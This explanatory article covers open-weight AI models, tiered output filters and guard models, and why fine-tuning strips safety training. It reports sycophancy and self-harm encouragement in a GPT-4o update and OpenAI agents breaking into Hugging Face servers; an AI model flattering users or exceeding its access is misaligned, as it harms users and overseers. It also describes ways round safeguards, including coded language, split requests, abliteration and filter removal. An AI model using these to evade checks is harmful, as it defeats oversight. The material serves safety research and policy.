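# Screening the outputs of open-weight AI models when fine-tuning can remove their safeguards

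## What are open-weight models and output screening?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Output screening means checking what a model produces before the user sees it and withholding anything that fails. Companies that run chatbots on their own servers do this routinely. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on computers the developer doesn't control, and the owners of those computers decide whether to screen its outputs.

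### What a download contains

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. The program converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies these by the weights in many successive layers, and calculates a probability for every word fragment that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. During training, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the predictions. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the weights as billions of parameters that represent the model's knowledge. The same weights also hold the model's habits, such as its tone and its tendency to decline certain requests.

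Someone who has those files can run the model offline, inspect its internal activity, train it further, edit the weights directly, or upload a changed copy for others. In practice, this depends on their hardware, since some open-weight models fit on a personal device while others need specialised machines (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Most of the capable open-weight models are currently Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

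People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to downloadable weights, and finally to weights released with training data and code and without restrictions on use. Meta's Llama models fall short of that last option because they come with a restrictive licence and without training code. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that open weights let you run a model, while open source lets you build a similar one. The distinction matters less for screening than the arguments over the name might suggest, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and to retrain it.

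### A model that must not give away the ending

Suppose a developer builds a model for talking about books, and wants it never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. A bookshop might fine-tune the book model on a few hundred of its own reviews so that it recommends novels in the shop's style. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and takes much more memory than running the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices, whose products the software adds to the original weights. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two added matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many.

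The difference in cost decides who can do what. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the people who might modify a model by their resources. They put LoRA within reach of a skilled developer with a single server, and full fine-tuning within reach of professional teams. (The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.)

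To keep the endings secret, the developer can use refusal training, which is a form of fine-tuning. After pretraining, the long first round on raw text, the developer trains the model on examples in which a reader asks who did it and the model politely declines. The model can still identify the culprit, because the novels were in its training text and the refusal examples changed only what it tends to answer. A bookseller who finds the refusals tiresome can fine-tune the model to answer such questions again, and many experiments have shown that this works.

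An output filter is a separate program, often a small guard model, that checks each answer before the reader sees it and blocks the ones that name the murderer. It does not change the model itself. Similar programs check the incoming question. Fortune (2025), reporting on OpenAI's decision to publish some of its own classifiers, compares such programs to extra security gates. Publishing a guard model gives other companies a ready-made check, but the AI safety professor David Krueger told the magazine that it also gives attackers a copy to practise on.

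Tamper resistance is the amount of data, computation and skill that an attacker who holds the weights needs to undo a safeguard. The book model's tamper resistance is low if fifty examples and a home computer are enough to get the murderer's name out of it, and higher if that takes a large collection of examples and weeks on rented hardware. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) state in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

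How hard it must be to remove a model's safeguards depends on who is trying, and only one person or team has to succeed. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip the safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download without any skill of their own. The relevant measure is therefore how much effort removal takes the most capable person willing to share the result, rather than the average user.

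### Who can enforce a check

The book model can run in three settings with exactly the same weights, and the spoiler filter fares differently in each.

| Where the model runs | Who can enforce an output check | What the original developer can do when a problem turns up |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service (website, app or API) | The developer, for every user | Change the filter, patch the model, close accounts, withdraw the model |
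| Another company's service, using downloaded weights | That company, for its own customers | Publish a fix and hope that the company adopts it; invoke the licence |
| The user's own machine | Only the user | Publish a new version, while the old copy keeps working |

People can use an open-weight model through a cloud host or an application without downloading anything. If the host installs a filter, it can be just as compulsory as one on the developer's own site. In the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI tells companies that they may have to add their own safeguards to replicate the protections on its service, because the weights do not include them.

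According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), a policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026 treats offering a model online and publishing its weights as separate decisions. Approval for the website or the API does not extend to the download. DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for download with the online service's protections switched off, since that is closer to what a third party would have.

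The table omits download platforms such as Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing models, because downloading a model is not running it. These platforms are still a chokepoint of sorts, since many users pass through them and someone can enforce a check there.

### Outside the model, in its behaviour, or missing from its knowledge

The spoiler filter is a safeguard outside the model, while refusal training builds one into the model's behaviour. The developer of the book model could also leave the final chapters out of the training data, so that the model never learns who did it. This is called pretraining data filtering.

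The three safeguards differ in what a person has to do to get the murderer's name. The person can avoid the filter by running the model without it, which Casper and colleagues call trivial for anyone who has access to the model. To get past the refusals, the person has to retrain the model, edit its weights, or find a wording that it doesn't refuse. If the chapters were missing from the training data, rewording the question doesn't help because the model never learned the name. The person has to supply the knowledge, either by training the model on the novel or by pasting the last chapter into the conversation. Tse and colleagues argue that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned, but that filtering the training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later.

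A model trained on only the first twenty chapters of a detective novel might still work out the murderer from the clues. Similarly, Casper and colleagues write that recent research suggests language models can infer general knowledge from its constituent pieces in the training data, and that nobody has a practical theory of which capabilities will emerge from which text. So a developer has to test the claim that a model never learned something, because the list of deleted documents does not prove it.

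Developers do not always keep these categories apart. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) summarises DeepSeek's policy, which distinguishes external guardrails at the service layer from safety inside the model. The policy places both the cleaning of pretraining data and later training on labelled examples in the second category. This grouping does little harm for a hosted service, but it seems too coarse for published weights, because a little retraining may undo the training on labelled examples, while the effects of data cleaning may last considerably longer.

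### Two meanings of "tiered"

Tiered screening applies successive checks to content. A first check that needs little compute runs on every answer, and more demanding checks or human reviewers examine only the answers it flags. For the book model, a simple search for the names of known murderers could run on every answer, and a slower guard model could then check whether a flagged answer reveals the plot or only mentions a character.

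Writers on AI policy also speak of tiers of access, which sort users rather than answers. In what is usually called a staged release, vetted testers get the model first, customers of a hosted service get it next, and the public gets the weights last, if at all. Z.AI did roughly this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company. Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access and the API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends a similar progression, in which a developer repeatedly chooses the most open option that the evidence supports.

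Content checks and access levels can work together, for example when a verified researcher gets answers that the filter would withhold from an anonymous visitor. But both require an operator who controls access to the model, because someone has to run the checks, and access levels exist only as long as some people lack the weights. Tse and colleagues observe that after a public release, no mechanism exists to admit some actors and exclude others.

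A complete scheme would screen outputs in successive checks, vary access by user, protect the weights against tampering, and judge an output by what it would enable someone to do instead of by its resemblance to known bad text. This combination is a proposal, but its parts exist separately. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly deploy safety-trained models together with input filters, output filters and other monitors. A few developers have staged their releases, and DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Nobody has publicly shown the full combination working for a model whose weights are already public.

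### Why developers publish weights, and why they cannot take them back

Privacy is one reason not to keep every capable model behind an API. A clinic that is not allowed to send patient notes to an outside company can keep them in its own building by running an open-weight model there.

Research is another reason to publish a model's parameters. Tse and colleagues point out that some work on alignment and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, requires direct access to the parameters, which an API does not give. Outside researchers can also audit a published model for flaws and check whether it behaves as its developer claims.

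Organisations also use open-weight models because they can adapt them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but much smaller organisations can fine-tune an existing one for a minority language or for legal drafting. Some users choose open-weight models to save money. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the British bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

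A recent incident supports the argument that defenders benefit from open-weight models. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, CBS News reports, the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Later that month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed with the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.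 The Hugging Face incident shows that a refusal can hinder a defender, but a single case cannot establish how often open models help defenders more than attackers.

These benefits do not make a mistaken release easier to correct. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A platform can take down its copy of a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but this does not remove copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version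 but cannot make anyone install it.

A company that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later if the model turns out to be safe. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them, so it is relying on the safeguards to withstand removal techniques that nobody has invented yet, as well as those it tested.

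## How does a tiered output filter work?

An output filter scores each answer against a written policy. Software then lets the answer through, withholds it or, in a tiered filter, sends it for closer review.

### One exchange, from policy to decision

The developer of the book model would first write the policy. "No spoilers" is too vague, because almost any remark about a plot spoils something. A usable version might forbid answers that identify the culprit or clear every suspect but one, but allow answers that list the suspects or discuss the detective's methods. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which accompanies one of its guard models, covers how to phrase such a policy and how long to make it.

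Suppose a reader asks whether the gardener has an alibi. The model replies that he doesn't, and adds that the inspector arrests him in the final chapter. Before showing the reply, the application sends it to a guard model together with the question and the policy. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guard from the French company Mistral that treats the task as a yes/no question, such as "Does this answer identify the culprit?" The guard is a small language model, so it calculates a number for every word that could come next. The software keeps only the numbers for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

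score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

If the number for "yes" is 1.2 and the number for "no" is −0.4 (both invented), the score is 0.83. Calvi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so their filter would flag this reply.

An operator can also set two thresholds. The bookshop might pass everything below 0.3, block everything above 0.9, and send the rest, including the reply about the gardener, to a stronger check. Lower thresholds catch more spoilers but also stop more harmless answers. The right thresholds depend on where the model is used. Calvi and colleagues point out that text suited to a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health platform.

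Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it, which leaves little time for a check. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard from the company Astroware AI that recalculates the score after every token, meaning a word or part of one. The filter stops the answer if a single token scores at least 0.975, which lets it catch very short answers, or if two in a row score at least 0.70, which catches answers that drift gradually into forbidden content. By the time the filter stops an answer, the reader has already seen some of the offending text, so Lenin and colleagues advise operators who cannot tolerate any leak to hold back a short stretch of output before displaying it.

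### Checking the request, the answer or the conversation

A filter on the request can stop an exchange before the main model runs, but it can't check an answer that hasn't been written yet. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into dangerous instructions several paragraphs in. The reverse also happens, when someone asks for something harmful and the model declines.

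A filter that checks only the answer lacks the context needed to interpret it. If a reader tells the book model to call every suspect by the name of a fruit, "it was the pear" looks harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that testers used this kind of coded language against an earlier Anthropic system, which checked requests and answers separately. The testers also scattered a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces of text. These disguises made the model less capable: Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one disguise and 49 per cent under another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

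Anthropic responded by checking each answer together with the request that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues tested this combined check and the older design with paid red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its developer can repair it. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The older design let through 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts. The combined check let through 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though a rate based on only 2 attacks is uncertain. The combined check needed about 50 per cent more computation.

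A guard that receives both the question and the answer may still base its score mostly on the question. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but only one was harmful. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 per cent of the pairs, both answers in 45.8 per cent and neither in 40.4 per cent, so the researchers concluded that it was mostly scoring the question. In its training data, nearly 98 per cent of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the question alone was usually enough to predict the label. The researchers partly corrected this with 106,043 additional answers built around the guard's mistakes.

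Some misuse only becomes visible over a whole conversation. For example, a reader could ask about each suspect's alibi in a separate message and work out the murderer by elimination. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that a monitor that checks each message separately processes each one once, while a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes the early ones repeatedly. For ten messages of 100 words each, the first monitor processes 1,000 words and the second processes 5,500.

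The benchmark suggests that small models can do some of this work. On harmful tasks split into parts, monitors that followed the sequence kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a model of two billion parameters. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On injection cases, where someone plants instructions in material that the model processes, one of the two monitor designs scored only 0.58 to 0.71 at any model size.

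### Guard models that anyone can download

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is a language model that classifies both requests and answers according to a list of risks, and later guards have followed this design. Many companies now publish guards, and they usually compare them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. A guard has to do reasonably well on both to get a high F1.

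The table shows average F1 for answers in English, as Lenin and colleagues report it across six benchmarks.

| Guard model | Publisher | Parameters | Can the operator write the policy? | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | No | 68.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | Nvidia | 4 billion | Yes | 80.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | Yes | 80.9 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Yes | 82.5 |
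| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Alibaba's Qwen team | 4 billion | No | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Astroware AI | 0.8 billion | No | 83.6 |

Lenin and colleagues took the other companies' figures from earlier reports and tuned HaloGuard's thresholds on the same benchmarks they used to score it. This tuning doesn't seem to have raised its score much. When they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and scored the guard on the other, its average dropped only to 83.3. Calvi and colleagues used a wider set of tests, which includes requests and other languages, and found that Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard both scored 84.9.

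An F1 above 80 still leaves many errors. Across all six benchmarks, HaloGuard missed 19.5 per cent of the harmful answers and flagged 14.3 per cent of the harmless ones. On one of them, WildGuardTest, it missed 30.1 per cent of the harmful answers. A version for 17 languages missed 22.2 per cent of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6 per cent in English. The benchmarks may account for some of these errors. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 mistakes by an intermediate version and attributed 19.4 per cent to wrong labels and 18.1 per cent to differences over policy, with some overlap.

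A guard with a lower F1 can raise fewer false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), a technical report that compares its authors' own guards with four public ones, found that Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8 per cent of the items in a false-alarm test, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged 17.8 to 29.2 per cent. Llama Guard 4's F1 on English text was 13 to 15 points lower, so it probably raises few false alarms because it flags less of everything.

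The guards also differ in how they reach a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that reason in writing about the operator's policy before they classify a text. This helps with unfamiliar rules: in Mistral's own test on policies that Shieldstral had not been trained on, the smaller OpenAI model scored 94.1 and Shieldstral 91.3. But writing out the reasoning takes time, and TechInformed reports that the delay and the computing power required can make it impractical to run the models on all traffic. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

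*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with only 0.3 billion parameters, which reached an F1 of 82.7 on answers and had up to 16.6 times less delay than guards built on large language models. An operator could run a guard this small on every answer and use a reasoning model only for the doubtful ones.

### Cascades and the arithmetic of rare harm

Engineers call this kind of tiered screening a cascade. The first check uses little compute, and a fair number of false alarms is acceptable because a flag there leads to a stronger check rather than a refusal.

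In this invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and the filter's two checks make errors independently. The first check, which uses little compute, catches 95 per cent of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It passes the exchanges it flags to a stronger check, which catches 95 per cent of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Human reviewers look at what the stronger check flags.

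| Out of 1,000,000 exchanges | 100 are harmful | 10 are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges that reach the stronger check | 95 | 9 or 10 |
| Harmless exchanges that reach the stronger check | about 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| Harmful exchanges that reach reviewers | about 90 | about 9 |
| Harmless exchanges that reach reviewers | about 200 | about 200 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | about 10 | about 1 |
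| Harmful share of the reviewers' cases | 31 per cent | 4 per cent |

When harm becomes ten times rarer, the reviewers' workload falls by less than a third, because most of it consists of false alarms and the number of harmless exchanges is almost the same. The share of reviewed cases that are harmful drops from nearly one in three to about one in 23, even though both checks are as accurate as before. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to approve cases without examining them properly, which would add human misses to the ones in the table.

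Running the stronger check on everything would miss only 5 of the 100 harmful exchanges instead of 10, but it would also send reviewers about 10,000 harmless ones. At five minutes a case, review would take roughly 840 hours, compared with 24 hours for the cascade. The operator could instead make the cheap check more sensitive. If it caught 99 per cent of harmful exchanges but also flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones, the cascade would miss about 6 harmful exchanges and send reviewers about 1,000 harmless ones.

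Assuming that the two checks make errors independently can understate how many harmless exchanges reach reviewers. An essay on poisons in detective fiction, for example, might trigger both checks for the same reason. Suppose the stronger check wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary traffic, and the cheap check flags all of those exchanges too. Reviewers would then receive about 10,000 harmless cases, as many as they would without the cheap check. Overlapping misses, however, reduce the total number missed, because an exchange that both checks would miss counts only once. An attacker can also evade the whole filter by finding a wording that gets past the cheap check.

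The same arithmetic makes benchmark error rates a poor guide to a filter's performance in a working service. HaloGuard's false-alarm rate of 14.3 per cent would produce about 143,000 flags in a million harmless exchanges. The benchmarks consist of difficult cases, and nearly half of their answers are harmful, so HaloGuard should raise false alarms much less often on questions about recipes and homework. An operator has to measure the actual rate on the service's own traffic.

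### A cascade on a hosted service

Cunningham and colleagues measured this on real traffic. They describe a series of filters for Anthropic's hosted Claude models, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

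Cunningham and colleagues' initial cascade checked every exchange with a classifier about a third the size of the stronger one and passed roughly 10 per cent of traffic on to the stronger one. If the stronger check uses 1 unit of compute each time it runs, the smaller check uses 0.33 units per exchange and the stronger one adds an average of 0.10. The smaller check therefore accounts for about 77 per cent of the total, which matches the figure they report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single combined check, although a newer, more efficient version of the stronger classifier would have given a threefold saving without any cascade.

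The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a language model generates an answer, it produces lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by a fixed set of weights and adds up the results to get a score. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. In the paper's illustration, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard model.

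If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs the stronger classifier and takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe. This works better than averaging the scores of two ordinary classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers' scores are more similar to each other than to the probe's, so the probe is more likely than a second classifier to catch what the first one misses.

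| System | Computing cost (older separate checks = 100) | High-risk attacks found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 per cent |
| Combined check | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 per cent |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 per cent |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 per cent |

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the final version alongside its live service. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic on for further checking, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05 per cent. The system used roughly 40 times less compute than the single combined check.

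The harm the system misses is harder to measure. The best probe, used alone, let about 1.4 per cent of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeed. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the complete system and found one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. None found a method that worked on all eight test questions. However, Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and finding one more or one fewer attack would change the rate considerably. Paid testing of the cascade of two classifiers also found no method that worked on every test question, but experts outside that programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

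Anthropic isn't alone in using probes. Google has added them to its production Gemini services, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

### Is a removable filter worth publishing?

All these results depend on someone choosing to run the filter. Lenin and colleagues describe their guard as providing a signal, while the application decides whether to stop the answer. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can choose an application that never calls the guard. A probe uses the model's activations, but it is a separate calculation and just as easy to leave out. For this reason, Casper and colleagues left output filters off their list of safeguards with distinct value for open-weight models.

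The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* nevertheless says such filters can be useful for preventing accidental harm. For example, if a school installs the book model with its filter on, pupils won't learn the ending by accident. Filters can also stop people who want to misuse a model but lack the skill to reconfigure it, although this protection weakens once somebody shares a version with the filter removed.

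The institute's remaining argument is that a guard helps honest developers who build products on the model. A small company may have no safety staff, but it can adapt a ready-made guard. Tse and colleagues warn that even well-meant fine-tuning can erode a model's own refusals, whereas fine-tuning the model leaves the guard unchanged.

David Krueger objects that publishing a guard gives attackers a copy to practise on. This objection applies mainly to companies that host the model and enforce the filter. An attacker can test thousands of wordings on the copy without risking an account, then try the successful ones on the host. A host can make this less effective by retraining the guard on its own data or adding a second, unpublished check.

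Publishing a filter could also reassure a developer more than it should. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers rate data curation and audits with full access to the model among the most important measures for open-weight releases, though they describe their ratings as best guesses. Publishing a filter still seems worthwhile because it helps people who want the protection. But when a developer estimates what determined misusers could do with the weights, it should assume that they will run the model without the filter.

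## Why does fine-tuning remove safeguards so easily?

Without its filter, the book model will usually still refuse to name the murderer. This refusal is easy to remove because refusal training changes when a model answers but leaves most of the information it has learned in place. A small change to the weights can therefore bring the answers back.

### The first few words of an answer

A language model chooses each token on the basis of the question and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

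P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

Training can make an answer very unlikely by lowering the probabilities of only its first few words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader asks the book model who the murderer is. Before refusal training, the model opens with "The murderer is" 98 per cent of the time and with "Sorry" 2 per cent of the time. After the first opening, it names the gardener 90 per cent of the time. Refusal training swaps the probabilities of the two openings, but after "The murderer is", the model still names the gardener 88 per cent of the time. The overall chance that the reader learns the ending drops from 88 per cent to under 2 per cent.

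Researchers measure such differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge:

KL = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the retrained model's probability for an option x, q(x) is the original model's, and the sum runs over all options. In the example, the divergence is about 3.7 for the opening and 0.002 for the name.

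Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They define a model's alignment as shallow if training changed its original probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal. When they made a model without safety training more likely to open with a stock refusal, that change alone made it about as safe as a model with safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, and proposes a design in which the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer, so that training affects more of the output.

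Safety training mainly changes the opening of a response, probably because that is the easiest part to change. The model already learned in pretraining that text beginning with "Sorry, I can't" nearly always continues as a refusal. Once the model produces that opening, the rest of the refusal follows, so little in the training pushes the model to change the answer it would otherwise have given. Someone who wants that answer back only has to change the opening again.

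If refusals are this superficial, framing a request differently should often get past them. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), which describes a method for measuring how deep a refusal goes, makes this point about models that still have hazardous knowledge beneath their refusals. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, an open-weight model helped over seven times as often when the testers called themselves researchers as when they called themselves terrorists. This is weak evidence that refusals are shallow, though, because a model that thoroughly understood the danger might also treat researchers and terrorists differently.

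Safeguards take little effort to remove because they are shallow, but deeper ones are not necessarily permanent. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) discusses methods that suppress a concept such as violence in the model's internal representations. People with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse these changes too, because anyone who has the weights can keep training them, including toward behavior the developer tried to prevent.

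### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

An earlier paper by Qi and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), showed that a model can lose its refusals without anyone intending it. By then, Meta had released its Llama models and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. The researchers found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets also weakened a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. They concluded that even impeccable safety training may not hold after someone customises the model.

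The shallow-refusal account suggests a reason. When the bookshop fine-tunes the book model on a few hundred of its own reviews, every example begins by giving the customer what they asked for. The training therefore pushes the first words of all answers slightly towards compliance, and no example pushes the other way. The bookshop would notice only if it asked the new model for some endings, which it has no particular reason to do.

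Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. So a company that adapts an open-weight model can't rely on the developer's safety tests, even if its own training data has nothing to do with the hazards those tests covered.

### Refusals, suppressed knowledge and new skills

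When people report that fine-tuning "removed the safeguards" of a model, they may mean any of three effects, some of which take far more resources to produce than others.

In the easiest case, fine-tuning only removes the model's refusals. The book model has already learned the murderer's name, and it stops refusing to give it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, says that refusal training fails within a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of examples. People can also remove refusals without further training by editing the weights directly, a method called abliteration.

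Fine-tuning can also recover knowledge that the developer tried to suppress. Suppose the developer of the book model goes beyond refusals and uses unlearning, a technique meant to make a finished model forget the endings. The model then gives wrong names even when it tries to answer. Bengio and colleagues write that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. (This figure does not measure how many examples it takes to remove refusals.) Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which some unlearning methods worked well on the model as released but stopped working after tampering.

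If so few examples are enough, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. If someone fine-tunes the book model on the endings of fifty novels and it then correctly names the murderers in five hundred others, it must have kept those names from pretraining, because they weren't in the examples. This reasoning holds only if the test questions cover material that the examples leave out, which is worth checking whenever a researcher claims to have recovered a lost capability.

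The remaining effect is that the model gains knowledge or skill it never had. To name the murderer in a novel published after its training, the book model needs the novel. To get better at constructing plots, it needs a lot of practice and some way of grading the results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers used this kind of training to try to make gpt-oss dangerous before its release. They assembled tasks related to biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For cybersecurity, they used hacking competitions in a coding environment. This kind of training requires people who can design suitable tasks and enough computing power for many attempts.

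| Effect of fine-tuning | Data | Computation | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of refusals | Few examples; even harmless data weakens refusals | A few training steps; minutes for a small model | Little, since free tools automate it |
| Recovery of suppressed knowledge | Fewer than 100 examples in some studies | Small, because the dataset is small | Enough to fine-tune a model and choose relevant examples |
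| Acquisition of new knowledge or skill | The missing material, or many tasks with a way to grade them | Depends on the skill and on the size of the model | Knowledge of the subject and of machine learning |

Fine-tuning can sometimes teach a model new knowledge at little cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers trained such models without data on viruses, then fine-tuned them on the excluded data. They found that recovering the lost performance would cost less than $100, although the cost rose with the size of the model. Protein models are much smaller than leading language models, and the researchers already had the missing data in a usable form. The cost would be different for someone who had to collect the data or teach a skill that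 no dataset captures.

Attackers may also come to need less expertise. According to the forum post, a capable AI agent can help an attacker with the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, so tamper resistance largely depends on how much the attacker has to spend. This seems plausible for routine fine-tuning. It is much less clear whether agents can also replace the subject knowledge that Wallace and colleagues needed to design their tasks.

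### Tests on current models

Researchers have shown that refusals can be removed in practice. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), engineers at the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one.

A study at RAND, an American policy research organisation, had a similar result for biology. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team evaluated several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. She says removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors. Guerra does not give a figure for the cost, but her team assessed both the models' capabilities and how easily their safeguards could be removed,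 which many demonstrations show separately.

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark scores a model out of 100 for how consistently it refuses requests that a terrorist might make, giving more weight to more serious subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 as released and about 3 after abliteration. Open-weight and closed models scored similarly as released, but every abliterated model failed.

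Reporters at the Financial Times also removed the guardrails from another Meta model, Llama 3.3, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware, according to their article in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

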